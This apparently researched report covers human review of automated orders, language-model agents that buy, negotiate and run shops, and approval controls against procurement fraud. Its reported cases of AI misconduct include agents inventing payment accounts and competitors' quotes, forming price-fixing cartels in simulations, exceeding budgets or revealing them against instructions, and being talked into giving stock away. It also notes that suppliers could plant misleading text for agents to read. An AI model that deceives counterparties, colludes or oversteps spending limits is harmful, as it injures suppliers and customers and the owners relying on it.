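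Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analysed demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies. According to Baek and colleagues' summary, small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones to improve it. A small change in the right direction reduces accuracy only when the forecast was already very close, so many of the small changes must have gone the wrong way or altered forecasts that needed no correction. A plausible explanation is that people make large changes when they have learned something specific, and small ones when they feel they should contribute. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, likewise concludes that many organisations would forecast better if they limited such adjustments.

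Planners can't be relied on to pick the right cases to override. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, by Xu and co-authors, reports a field experiment on how store managers responded to automated replenishment. Managers postponed orders that the system recommended, placed orders that it hadn't, and inflated quantities. They departed from its advice most when the algorithm was precise, and tended to follow it when demand was hard to predict and their own judgment would have been most useful. The researchers call this the compliance trap. Their abstract, from a 2022 talk, gives no figures, so the cost of the trap remains unclear.

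Managers at one car-parts retailer were a little better at choosing which recommendations to override. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that the odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand. These differences are small, given that managers overrode 48% of all recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they changed a recommendation that they should probably have left alone, so about four in five overrides were probably mistakes. The study covers one product category and uses existing records, without randomly chosen stores for comparison.

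Some of those overrides had nothing to do with better information. When managers overrode a recommendation, they reduced the stock in only 7% of cases for company-owned stores but 37% for independent stores. Independent owners watch their cash more closely, and managers said that the owners saw the model as a sales ploy. The managers gave way to them and often left out parts that would have sold. *Human-machine interaction in order decisions*, which covers about 180,000 orders, shows that incentives also affected planners at an equipment manufacturer, who raised orders when uncertainty increased and lowered them to reduce the value of the inventory. A firm that asks for a reason with each override can at least separate overrides based on new information, such as a supplier closing a factory, from those made because a store owner complained.

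### Choosing orders for review

Last year's gross margin is a simple way to choose which products a person should review. Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products in the 2025 experiment by this margin and measured the effect of the merchants' changes in each tenth of the ranking. The 20% of products with the highest margins brought 97% of the net gain. Among products between the 10th and 40th percentiles, the changes lowered profit. By these figures, merchants who worked only on the top 30% would have earned the chain about 7% more than merchants who worked on everything. The cut-off might differ in another year, and new products need a separate rule because they have no margin from last year.

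A classifier, a model that sorts cases into groups, can use many more features of an order. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, trained several on four years of procurement orders from a large manufacturer of materials-handling equipment. The manufacturer's software recommended each order, and a planner reviewed the recommendation and could change it. In an earlier version of the study, reported in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023), planners changed only 35 of every 1,000 recommendations (3.5%), and 14 of those 35 changes (40%) were improvements.

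To train such a classifier, a firm must first label which past orders the planners improved. It can often do this by calculating, from the parts' later use, what the system's recommended quantity would have cost, then comparing that with the cost of the planner's order. The classifier learns what the improved orders had in common and estimates the probability that a planner would improve each new recommendation. Planners then review only the recommendations at or above a threshold the firm sets, and the rest go through without review.

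The threshold should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Imdahl and colleagues treat it much like a newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller decides each morning how many copies to buy. Suppose a copy costs 40 cents and sells for $1, and unsold copies are worthless. The seller loses 60 cents of profit for each copy they are short and 40 cents for each copy left over. They should buy enough to meet demand on 60% of days, because 60/(60 + 40) = 0.6. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 copies, that means buying 160.

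A firm that reviews too few orders loses improvements, and one that reviews too many wastes its planners' time. Suppose a missed improvement costs $76, after subtracting the cost of the review that would have found it, and an unproductive review costs $4, including the occasional change for the worse. The threshold is then

**cost of an unproductive review / (cost of an unproductive review + cost of a missed improvement) = 4/(4 + 76) = 5%**

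A planner should see every order with at least a 5% chance of improvement, even though 19 out of 20 reviews at that threshold won't improve the order. This is equivalent to checking whether the value formula is positive for each order. A firm that sets the threshold at 50%, as if both mistakes cost the same, would send its planners far too few orders.

Imdahl and colleagues used their classifier to automate about 84% of the recommendations. It kept about 48% of the planners' improvements, three times the 16% that random automation at the same rate would have kept. The manufacturer would free its planners from handling most orders and avoid many of the changes that make a recommendation worse, but it would lose about half of the planners' improvements. These results come from records of past orders, and the planners might behave differently if they saw only the difficult ones.

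Two live experiments at Zalando, the online fashion retailer, support selecting overrides by their predicted quality, although they concern prices and not orders. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* reports that Zalando raised profits significantly by blocking the price changes that were forecast to do badly. When it blocked all human changes, revenue fell and profits did not change significantly, because it lost the good changes along with the bad. Zalando's employees still had to work out each price change before the software could block it. The equipment manufacturer's planners would save that time, because the classifier is applied before they look at the order.

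### The training data that automation removes

The firm trains the classifier on planners' decisions. Once it automates an order, no planner reviews that order, so nobody learns whether a planner would have improved it. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the firm makes it worse each time it automates more orders. When the firm retrains the classifier, the only new examples are orders that the old classifier flagged for review.

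Suppose the classifier has learned that planners almost never improve orders for steel castings, so the firm automates them. A year later, the foundry starts delivering late. A planner who saw the orders would ring the foundry and order earlier, but no planner sees them. The records therefore contain no improved casting orders, so the retrained classifier again treats castings as safe to automate. The classifier can look more accurate, because the firm tests it only on the orders that reach planners.

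Imdahl and colleagues therefore include the value of learning when they choose the threshold. In the example above, suppose each review also provides a training example worth $1. An unproductive review then costs $3 instead of $4, and a missed improvement costs $77 instead of $76. The threshold falls from 5% to 3.75%, and planners review somewhat more orders. In the study, the classifiers stayed accurate over time, even though the automated orders could not be used as training data and the orders changed considerably.

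Lowering the threshold does not help with castings if the classifier gives them a probability close to zero, so the firm should also send planners a few orders chosen at random from those it would otherwise automate. Random sampling finds missed improvements slowly. Suppose planners would improve 14 of every 1,000 orders, and 7 of those are among the 840 that the firm automates. A random 2% sample of the automated orders is about 17 orders, and it would catch only about one missed improvement in every 7,000 recommendations. The firm can learn faster by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and wherever something has recently changed, such as a supplier or a delivery route. It should mark the randomly chosen orders in its records so that it can weight each one correctly in training.

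### Language models as inventory managers

Language-model agents can read a promotion calendar or a supplier's email, so they could take over some of planners' work. They can also repeat planners' mistakes. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models for errors that people make in ordering experiments. One error is ordering too close to average demand. In the newsvendor problem, for example, a seller who should buy 160 newspapers might buy only 155 because average demand is 150. Another is ordering more after a busy day, even when one day's demand does not help predict the next day's. Most of the models made such errors to some degree. GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided them in the newsvendor problem but did poorly on the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow larger from the shop back to the factory.

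Baek and colleagues found a related weakness in Gemini 3 Flash. They raised the newsvendor ratio from 0.50 to 0.95 by varying the profit on a sale and the cost of holding stock. A good planner would hold much more stock at the higher ratio, but Gemini barely responded. It had stock left over in 74% of periods at the lower ratio and 76% at the higher one, while the formula's share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60%. Language models were better than the formula at detecting shifts in demand or missing orders, but they sometimes mistook random variation for a shift.

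Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play an ordering game in a classroom, with three products based on real sales data. The scores are averages over the three products.

| Who decides the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
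| Person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People with the final say did better than the language model alone, partly by noticing lost orders that the model missed. Guiding the model every four periods brought no such gain. The comparison favours having a person approve or change each order over having one give only periodic guidance, at least with this model and this form of guidance.

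The game leaves out most of what makes review difficult. Each participant managed one product at a time and could think about every order, while a planner may face hundreds of order lines in a morning. Automation bias is also less likely in a short game than after months on the job. The models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, were lighter versions of what their makers offered in 2025, and stronger models may miss fewer lost orders. A firm considering a 2026 agent should therefore test it in shadow mode on the firm's own orders, including some with lost deliveries and unusual costs.

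### Which order lines to send to a person

The evidence supports sending an order line to a planner in any of these cases:

- The product is new, with less than about a year of sales.
- The product was among the 20% that earned the most gross margin last year.
- Somebody at the firm knows something relevant that the system has no way to take into account, such as a cancelled promotion or a missing delivery.
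- A classifier trained on the firm's own past overrides puts the chance of an improvement above the threshold.

All other lines can go through without review, except the random sample that keeps the classifier up to date. The one-year and 20% limits are starting points, and the 20% limit comes from a single spare-parts chain. A firm should adjust both once it has tested overrides at random sites.

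A planner who disagrees with an order should first look for an input to change, such as the forecast or the delivery time, and let the system recalculate. If no input fits the planner's reason, the planner changes the order directly and writes the reason down. When the same reason recurs, the firm can add it to the system and send fewer order lines to planners. Small changes without a stated reason are the easiest to forbid, since they take time and often make forecasts worse.

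A firm that is just starting can apply the first three conditions immediately, but it needs data before it can train the classifier. If planners improve 14 out of every 1,000 recommendations, they must review more than 20,000 to produce 300 improvements for training.

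## Choosing suppliers, negotiating and spending with language-model agents

When software reorders a known product from a known supplier, it mainly has to decide how much to buy. A language-model agent can also choose the supplier, negotiate the price and commit the money. Companies have tried such agents in small shops, in an office marketplace and in contracts with minor suppliers. The agents usually reach sensible deals, but they make mistakes that few human buyers would make, such as ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove.

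### How an agent makes a purchase

Suppose a factory asks an agent to buy 200 pairs of safety goggles for at most $2,000. The agent searches the web for sellers, emails three of them for quotes, compares the replies, bargains with the most promising seller, and places the order or pays. After each step, the system adds the result to the text that the language model reads before the next step. This text has a maximum length, called the context window. In a job that runs for weeks, the model loses access to the oldest material unless the system stores it elsewhere.

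While searching for sellers, the agent may invent a delivery date. When it compares quotes, it may mistake the price of a box of ten for the price of one pair. When it negotiates, it may accept a poor price, exceed the $2,000 limit or give in to a seller who simply insists. It may also order goggles that it already ordered last week, because the earlier order is no longer in its context window. A manager who approves the purchase order can see from it whether the total is under $2,000, but not whether another seller quoted less or the agent made up the delivery date.

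### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the AI company set up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. In the first phase, an agent running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and also played the wholesaler, though the agent was not told this, so the agent dealt with real customers but did not have to bargain with real suppliers.

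The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent quoted prices for metal cubes, which were popular with employees, without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of cubes that it then priced below cost. For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. One employee pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when almost every customer was an employee. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

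For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave the agent customer records, a web browser, a permanent view of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The agent still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. Anthropic also added a second agent, acting as chief executive, that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Weekly losses became rare during this phase.

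According to Anthropic, one of the changes that helped most was requiring the agent to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic cannot separate the effect of this procedure from the effects of the newer models and better tools. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

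### When one model approves another

The supervising agent was less useful than the procedure. After the agent started work, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The supervisor refused more than 100 of the shop agent's requests to be financially lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of the supervisor.

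Counting only discounts can miss this kind of shift, because a discount costs the seller part of the price and a refund costs all of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop sells items for $10 and in one month grants 100 discounts of 25%, which cost it $250, and 10 refunds, which cost it $100. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the discounts cost $50 and the refunds cost $300, so the total is still $350.

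The supervisor also missed errors that the shop agent had missed. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses.

A second check catches only the errors that the checker can recognise. Suppose an agent proposes a bad deal in 10% of cases. If a supervisor misses one in five of these, it approves bad deals in 2% of all cases (10% × 20%). If the supervisor tends to accept the same arguments as the agent and misses four in five, the figure rises to 8%. Planted errors may not reveal this weakness, so a firm should also test the supervisor on the agent's own past mistakes.

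The shop is a single case with no comparison shop that ran without a supervisor, so it does not prove that models are useless as reviewers. Its supervisor also had to promote sales targets as well as judge requests. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested as reviewers caught nearly all planted errors when given the evidence. Anthropic's third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, did better than the supervisor, and Anthropic credits this partly to a clear division of work. A sensible reviewing agent would therefore have one narrow job and information that didn't come from the agent it reviews. It could, for example, compare an order with the seller's original quote. A model from a different developer might share fewer weaknesses with the agent it reviews, but Anthropic did not test that.

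### Shops run by agents in 2026

Andon Labs has since opened two public businesses that agents run. For one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, it signed a lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent running on a Claude model $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, about half of the loss if it came out of the same money, and a human manager would have had to pay it too. The shop was still losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

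The agent's conduct is more informative than the loss. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, the agent offered to send it through a payment service where it had no account. So the eagerness to please and the invented facts seen in 2025 appeared again in 2026, at least in this shop.

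Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of hiring, permits and stock at a café in Stockholm. *The barista is human* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the café had taken in more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April, and less than $5,000 of its $21,000 starting budget remained. Andon Labs blames part of the spending on one-off opening costs, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent did set up accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers without trouble.

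Its orders were much worse. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Besides the eggs, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) relates in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. An Andon Labs employee suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. If so, ordinary stock software would be a less expensive way to prevent duplicate orders than a reviewer, because it can show the agent what is on the shelf and on the way before every order. The software would not have stopped the egg order, because the agent apparently didn't take into account what the baristas knew about the kitchen.

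Simulations allow many more trials than two shops do. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and must deal with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

In these simulations, several 2026 models treated other people badly on the owner's behalf. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also made up competitors' quotes, and that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a version in which agents compete.

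Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier models but showed no deception of the kind seen in them, though it still took part in some price cartels. A firm that compared models by final balance alone would have ranked it lower. The simulation rewards only money, so it may exaggerate how often an agent would deceive a real supplier under more balanced instructions. Still, a manager who approves only the final price can't notice an invented quote, so somebody also has to read a sample of the agent's messages.

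### Automated negotiation at Walmart and other large buyers

Walmart's negotiation chatbot is the best-known commercial case. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that hiring more buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained. The chatbot therefore mostly did work that no human buyer was doing.

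Walmart first tried the chatbot on about 100 suppliers of things it uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. It hoped to reach deals with 20% of them but reached deals with 64%, in an average of 11 days. It saved 1.5% of the spending it negotiated, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, which repeats the figures from Harvard Business Review. Walmart then improved the scripts and extended the programme to suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa. *How Walmart Automated Supplier* (2022), a reposted copy of the article, reports that the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached there and saved 3% on average.

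If savings apply only to closed deals and the contracts are of similar size, the later figures work out to savings of about 2% of spending across all suppliers approached (68% of 3%), compared with about 1% in the pilot. The difference may not be due to the better scripts, because the suppliers were also different.

These figures appear to come from Walmart and its vendor, Pactum, and they have no comparison group. Some suppliers might have lowered their prices for anyone who asked. Walmart could measure what the chatbot adds by sending a randomly chosen half of suppliers a plain letter asking for better terms instead. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* relays Pactum's claim that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at the same time and saved an average of 3%, and adds that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human.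 Some suppliers in the pilot, however, would have liked to meet a buyer in person.

The 2022 results also come from an older kind of software. The chatbot followed scenarios and scripts that people had written, and suppliers complained that they could not go back to an earlier step. A fixed script frustrates suppliers, but it limits what the chatbot can offer. An agent that writes its own messages can propose a clause that nobody at the firm has considered, such as the onion contract. A buyer who sees a 68% deal rate in a sales presentation should therefore ask which kind of software achieved it.

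Large buyers differ in how much of a negotiation they leave to the software. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, while Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used semi-autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. Its examples are consistent with people leaving the most repetitive deals to the software, but it does not compare results with and without human approval.

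People still set the limits for deals that an agent closes without human approval. Pactum's sales page *Capture savings* says that customers set rules and thresholds before launch, with different limits for each region or category, and that anything outside those limits goes to the customer's staff. This is review by exception. As with *Flowr*, a buyer should ask whether ordinary code or the language model applies the thresholds.

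Pactum suggests starting with about 150 negotiations, which is enough to estimate the deal rate roughly. If 68% of 150 suppliers agree, the true rate probably lies between about 60% and 75%. A pilot of this size cannot rule out rare bad contracts, however. Even if it contains none, their true share could be as high as 2%.

### What happens when agents bargain with agents

Controlled studies can measure bad deals directly, because the researchers set the budgets and costs. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models, released in 2025 or earlier, bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses. The instructions gave the buyer a budget and the seller the wholesale cost, and each was supposed to walk away from any deal that broke its limit.

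| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The weakest models did worst, but good bargainers did not always keep to their budgets. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but went over budget far more often than GPT-4o-mini. The test was deliberately hard. Some budgets were 20% below the seller's cost, and in those cases the only correct outcome was no deal. None of the models overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so ordinary purchases with realistic budgets should lead to fewer violations than the table shows.

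Buyers with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Several models paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer disclosed it, despite instructions to avoid doing so. The seller then asked for about that amount. Some weaker models also kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit.

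A firm can prevent some of this by limiting what it tells the agent. The factory that needs goggles could give its agent a target price of $1,500 and keep the $2,000 limit in the purchasing software, which would block any order above that amount. The agent then could not reveal the limit or settle early because an offer fell below it, and the firm would not have to rely on the model to respect it. Zhu and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

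The price also depends on the other party's agent. When Zhu and colleagues paired weak buyer agents with a strong seller agent, the weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did, or $10,000 to $20,000 more on $1 million of purchases. Weak seller agents facing a strong buyer earned 7% to 14% less.

Stronger models do not always get better deals, so a vendor's general ranking is a poor guide to how its agent will do against a particular supplier's software. In Liang and Xu's newer experiments, a buyer who knows how much demand to expect negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and obtained 95.4% of the possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic solution. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer received on average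 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' models, Qwen's most capable version kept only 27% of the profit when it was the seller.

Instructions to agents affected bargaining results in one study but had little effect in another. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from a delay, and these settings explained 90% of the variation in profit shares that they could attribute to their design. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), some people asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on the prices they got once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The difference makes sense because the delay settings changed each side's stated interest in settling, and both sides knew them, while a request to be aggressive mainly changed the tone.

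In *Project Deal*, Anthropic had agents trade real belongings with one another on behalf of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. Each agent had $100 of real money, and no person approved any deal. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets without real exchanges. Two of them mixed Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, with Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

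Opus bought the same item for $2.45 less than Haiku and sold it for $2.68 more, differences of about 12% to 13% of the average price. The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on average on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, and people represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Satisfaction is therefore a poor test of a purchasing agent, and so is a manager's approval if the manager sees only the final price. The manager needs to compare that price with something, such as last year's price or two other quotes.

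One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard that he already owned. The price may have been good, but a ten-minute interview had not brought out the fact that he owned one. If the agent had asked him before buying, he could have stopped the purchase immediately.

### Purchases an agent can make alone

The cost of errors and of review gives a rough limit by value. Suppose a review costs $15 in time and delay, and the reviewer corrects 60% of bad purchases without spoiling good ones. If p is again the share of decisions that are wrong, review is worthwhile for purchases above

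**15 / (p × 0.6 × share of the price lost in a bad purchase)**

The figures below are invented, but they show how much the kind of purchase matters.

| Purchase | p | Share of price lost | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known supplier, cheap to cancel | 3% | 5% | $16,700 |
| Known supplier, no cancellation | 3% | 20% | $4,200 |
| New supplier, paid in advance | 6% | 100% | $420 |

The first limit holds only if somebody notices the mistake in time to cancel. In the third case, both the error rate and the loss are higher, so review is worth its cost for a purchase one-fortieth the size. A firm therefore needs different limits for different purchases, because a single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

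Real trials offer little evidence about large sums. The average item in *Project Deal* cost about $20. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records that the company's seven vending machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people by that month. Walmart's programme is larger, but it dealt with minor suppliers that Walmart already used. The evidence on agents choosing and paying unfamiliar suppliers is mainly anecdotal, such as the example of the café's wholesale accounts.

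The evidence therefore supports letting an agent make low-value repeat purchases if the firm knows the supplier and can cancel. It also supports letting an agent renegotiate standard terms with small existing suppliers, within limits people set. In both cases, ordinary software should check the total, the expected profit and any open orders before the agent commits the firm. An agent can search for new suppliers and draft orders freely if a person checks its claims before the firm relies on them.

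A person should approve the first order from a new supplier, any large advance payment, and any type of contract the firm has not used before. The approver should see the competing quotes and the supplier's own messages, because the agent's summary may contain the same made-up details as the order.

Unfamiliar suppliers should also be treated differently because they may try to manipulate the agent. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters talked the vending agent into giving away its entire stock. A dishonest supplier has more to gain than they had, and could make false claims or put misleading text where the agent will read it. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase of its office shop, so the results don't show how well such defences work. Until a firm has tested its own agent against hostile suppliers, a limit the agent cannot change protects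 the firm better than an instruction to be careful.

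## Approvals meant to prevent fraud and favouritism in purchasing

A firm has to guard against dishonesty among its own staff as well as its suppliers. A buyer may order from a friend's company, pay for goods that never arrive, or take a kickback, a secret payment from a supplier in return for an order. Many purchase approvals exist to prevent this, and a firm would want them even if its buyers never made honest mistakes. Software doesn't take bribes, but using it gives new power to the people who set its criteria and supply its data.

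### Three controls against dishonest buying

Separation of duties means that nobody can handle a whole purchase alone. One person asks for the goods, another places the order, a third confirms the delivery and a fourth pays, so a dishonest buyer needs an accomplice. The person who places orders also shouldn't be able to add names to the supplier list, because a buyer who could do both could invent a company and order from it.

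An approval threshold is the amount above which someone more senior must approve a purchase. It directs managers' attention to large sums, but a buyer with a $5,000 limit can avoid it by splitting a $9,000 purchase into two orders of $4,500.

The third control is matching, in which a clerk or a program compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice before the firm pays. If a factory orders 200 pairs of goggles at $9, receives 180 and gets a bill for 200, the invoice is $180 too high. Firms usually tolerate small differences so that a few dollars of postage don't hold up a payment. A supplier who knows that the tolerance is 2% can overcharge by 1.9% every time, which comes to $19,000 on $1 million of purchases.

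None of these controls reliably stops a kickback. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay $11 for the $9 goggles and splits the extra $2 with the seller. The order, delivery record and invoice all match, and the total may be well below the threshold. Somebody has to compare the price with other prices to notice the problem.

### What software can check

Software can do most of the comparing for every purchase, but it cannot verify that the records it compares are true.

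| Fraud | What software can check | What an independent person must check |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice for goods that never arrived | Whether order, delivery record and invoice agree | Whether the goods are there |
| Order split to avoid approval | Total orders from one supplier over a month | Whether there was a good reason for separate orders |
| Invented supplier | Whether its bank account or address matches an employee's | Whether the company exists and sells these goods |
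| Kickback | Whether the price is above past prices and other quotes | Whether the other quotes were genuine and the requirements fair |

A person who checks a purchase is independent if they gain nothing from it and don't work for the buyer. If the buyer can enter the delivery record, matching it to the order only compares two things the buyer wrote, however good the software is.

A language-model agent that can add suppliers, place orders, confirm deliveries and make payments combines duties that no careful firm would give to one employee. Dividing the work among several agents helps if each has only the permissions for its own step. But an administrator who can rewrite all the agents' instructions can still control a purchase from start to finish.

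### When approval made purchases more expensive

Approvals meant to prevent fraud can cost more than the fraud itself. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. Officers there normally need a government auditor's approval before a purchase can go through. The researchers shifted authority from the auditors to one group of officers, offered a second group a financial reward for good performance, did both for a third, and left the rest as a comparison group.

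Officers with more authority paid 9% less for goods of no lower quality. Some of them may still have taken kickbacks, but prices would probably have risen if most had used their new freedom to enrich themselves.

The gain was larger where the auditor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year, plausibly because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. The financial reward alone had little effect, except for officers whose auditor approved purchases promptly. This makes sense because an officer cannot earn a reward for good buying if the auditor decides when anything gets bought.

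VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and suggests giving officers more autonomy, with rigorous audits afterwards. It also warns that a job with more freedom might attract more dishonest people over time. The experiment could not measure this because it changed the authority of officers already in post.

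### When discretion led to favouritism

A reform in Hungary had the opposite result. It let public buyers use a much more discretionary procedure for contracts below a certain value, but required auctions for larger ones. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive firms, and benefited firms with political connections. Szucs identified these connections by looking for politicians among the firms' representatives.

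The number of contracts changed sharply at the threshold, which indicates that buyers set contract values to avoid auctions. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examines Czech construction contracts around changes to such thresholds in 2012 and 2016, and also finds contracts concentrated at the thresholds.

A firm can check whether its own orders cluster just below an approval limit. Suppose managers must approve anything above $10,000, and last year the firm placed 90 orders between $9,500 and $10,000 but only 20 between $10,000 and $10,500. Ordinary variation in prices is unlikely to explain that difference. Buyers may have kept some of the 90 orders under the limit only to avoid a slow approver, so the count is a reason to check those orders but does not prove fraud.

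An AI purchasing agent might split a large order into smaller ones without any dishonest intent, if it must buy quickly and has read that orders above $10,000 wait two days for approval. The purchasing software should therefore apply the threshold to the total ordered from each supplier over a month, rather than to each order.

### Why the results differ

Ferenc Szucs of Stockholm University writes in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* that discretion lets buyers use their expertise but can lead to favouritism if their incentives are wrong. The approver's incentives matter too, because an auditor who gains nothing from a low price and risks blame for approving a bad purchase has little reason to hurry. In Punjab, requiring approval apparently did more damage than the officers did without it, whereas in Hungary the buyers did more damage than the auction rules.

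The two governments also gave discretion to different people. In Punjab, the researchers decided which officers would have more authority, so the 9% is an average over honest and dishonest officers. In Hungary, buyers could give themselves discretion by keeping a contract below the threshold, and those who wanted to favour somebody had the most reason to do so. Szucs used a statistical model to account for this. A firm that offers a faster route to any buyer who asks should expect a worse result than one that chooses who gets it.

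A rough calculation shows how much depends on the approver. Suppose that waiting for approval makes every purchase more expensive, and that the approver stops some of the purchases with an inflated price. The approval saves money only if the share of inflated purchases is greater than

**price increase from waiting / (share of inflated purchases stopped × overcharge)**

Suppose inflated purchases cost 20% too much, the approver stops half of them, and waiting for approval adds 5% to all prices. Half of all purchases would have to be inflated for the approval to pay for itself, since 5/(0.5 × 20) = 50%. If the approver answers the same day and the wait adds only 0.5%, the figure falls to 5%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out deterrence, which could matter a lot because a buyer who expects a check may never try to cheat. Even so, a firm that worries about fraud should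 measure how long each approver takes before it adds another.

### Steering a buyer that takes no bribes

The Punjab result only partly applies to software that chooses suppliers. An approver who delays payment will make suppliers charge more whether a person or a program chose them. But a program has no private interest in the deal, so approving each purchase does less to prevent corruption. Anyone who wants to steer the contract has to influence the criteria, the supplier list or the data instead.

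Suppose software awards a contract for school furniture. Firm A bids $100,000 and scores 50 out of 100 for experience. Firm B bids $115,000 and scores 90. For price, the lowest bid gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, so B gets 87.

| Weight of price and experience | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 90.0 | 87.6 | A |
| 70% and 30% | 85.0 | 87.9 | B |

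Someone who moves 10 percentage points of weight from price to experience gives the contract to B and adds $15,000 to the cost. The change may be justified, since experienced firms often do better work. But a manager who approves the award sees only that B has the highest score and that the software added it up correctly.

The same person could also favour B without changing the weights, by giving A a lower experience score, removing a cheaper third firm from the supplier list, or requiring a kind of hinge that only B makes. A bribed administrator can steer every purchase that uses the rule, whereas a bribed buyer can steer only the purchases they handle, and none of the purchases made under the rule will look unusual next to the others.

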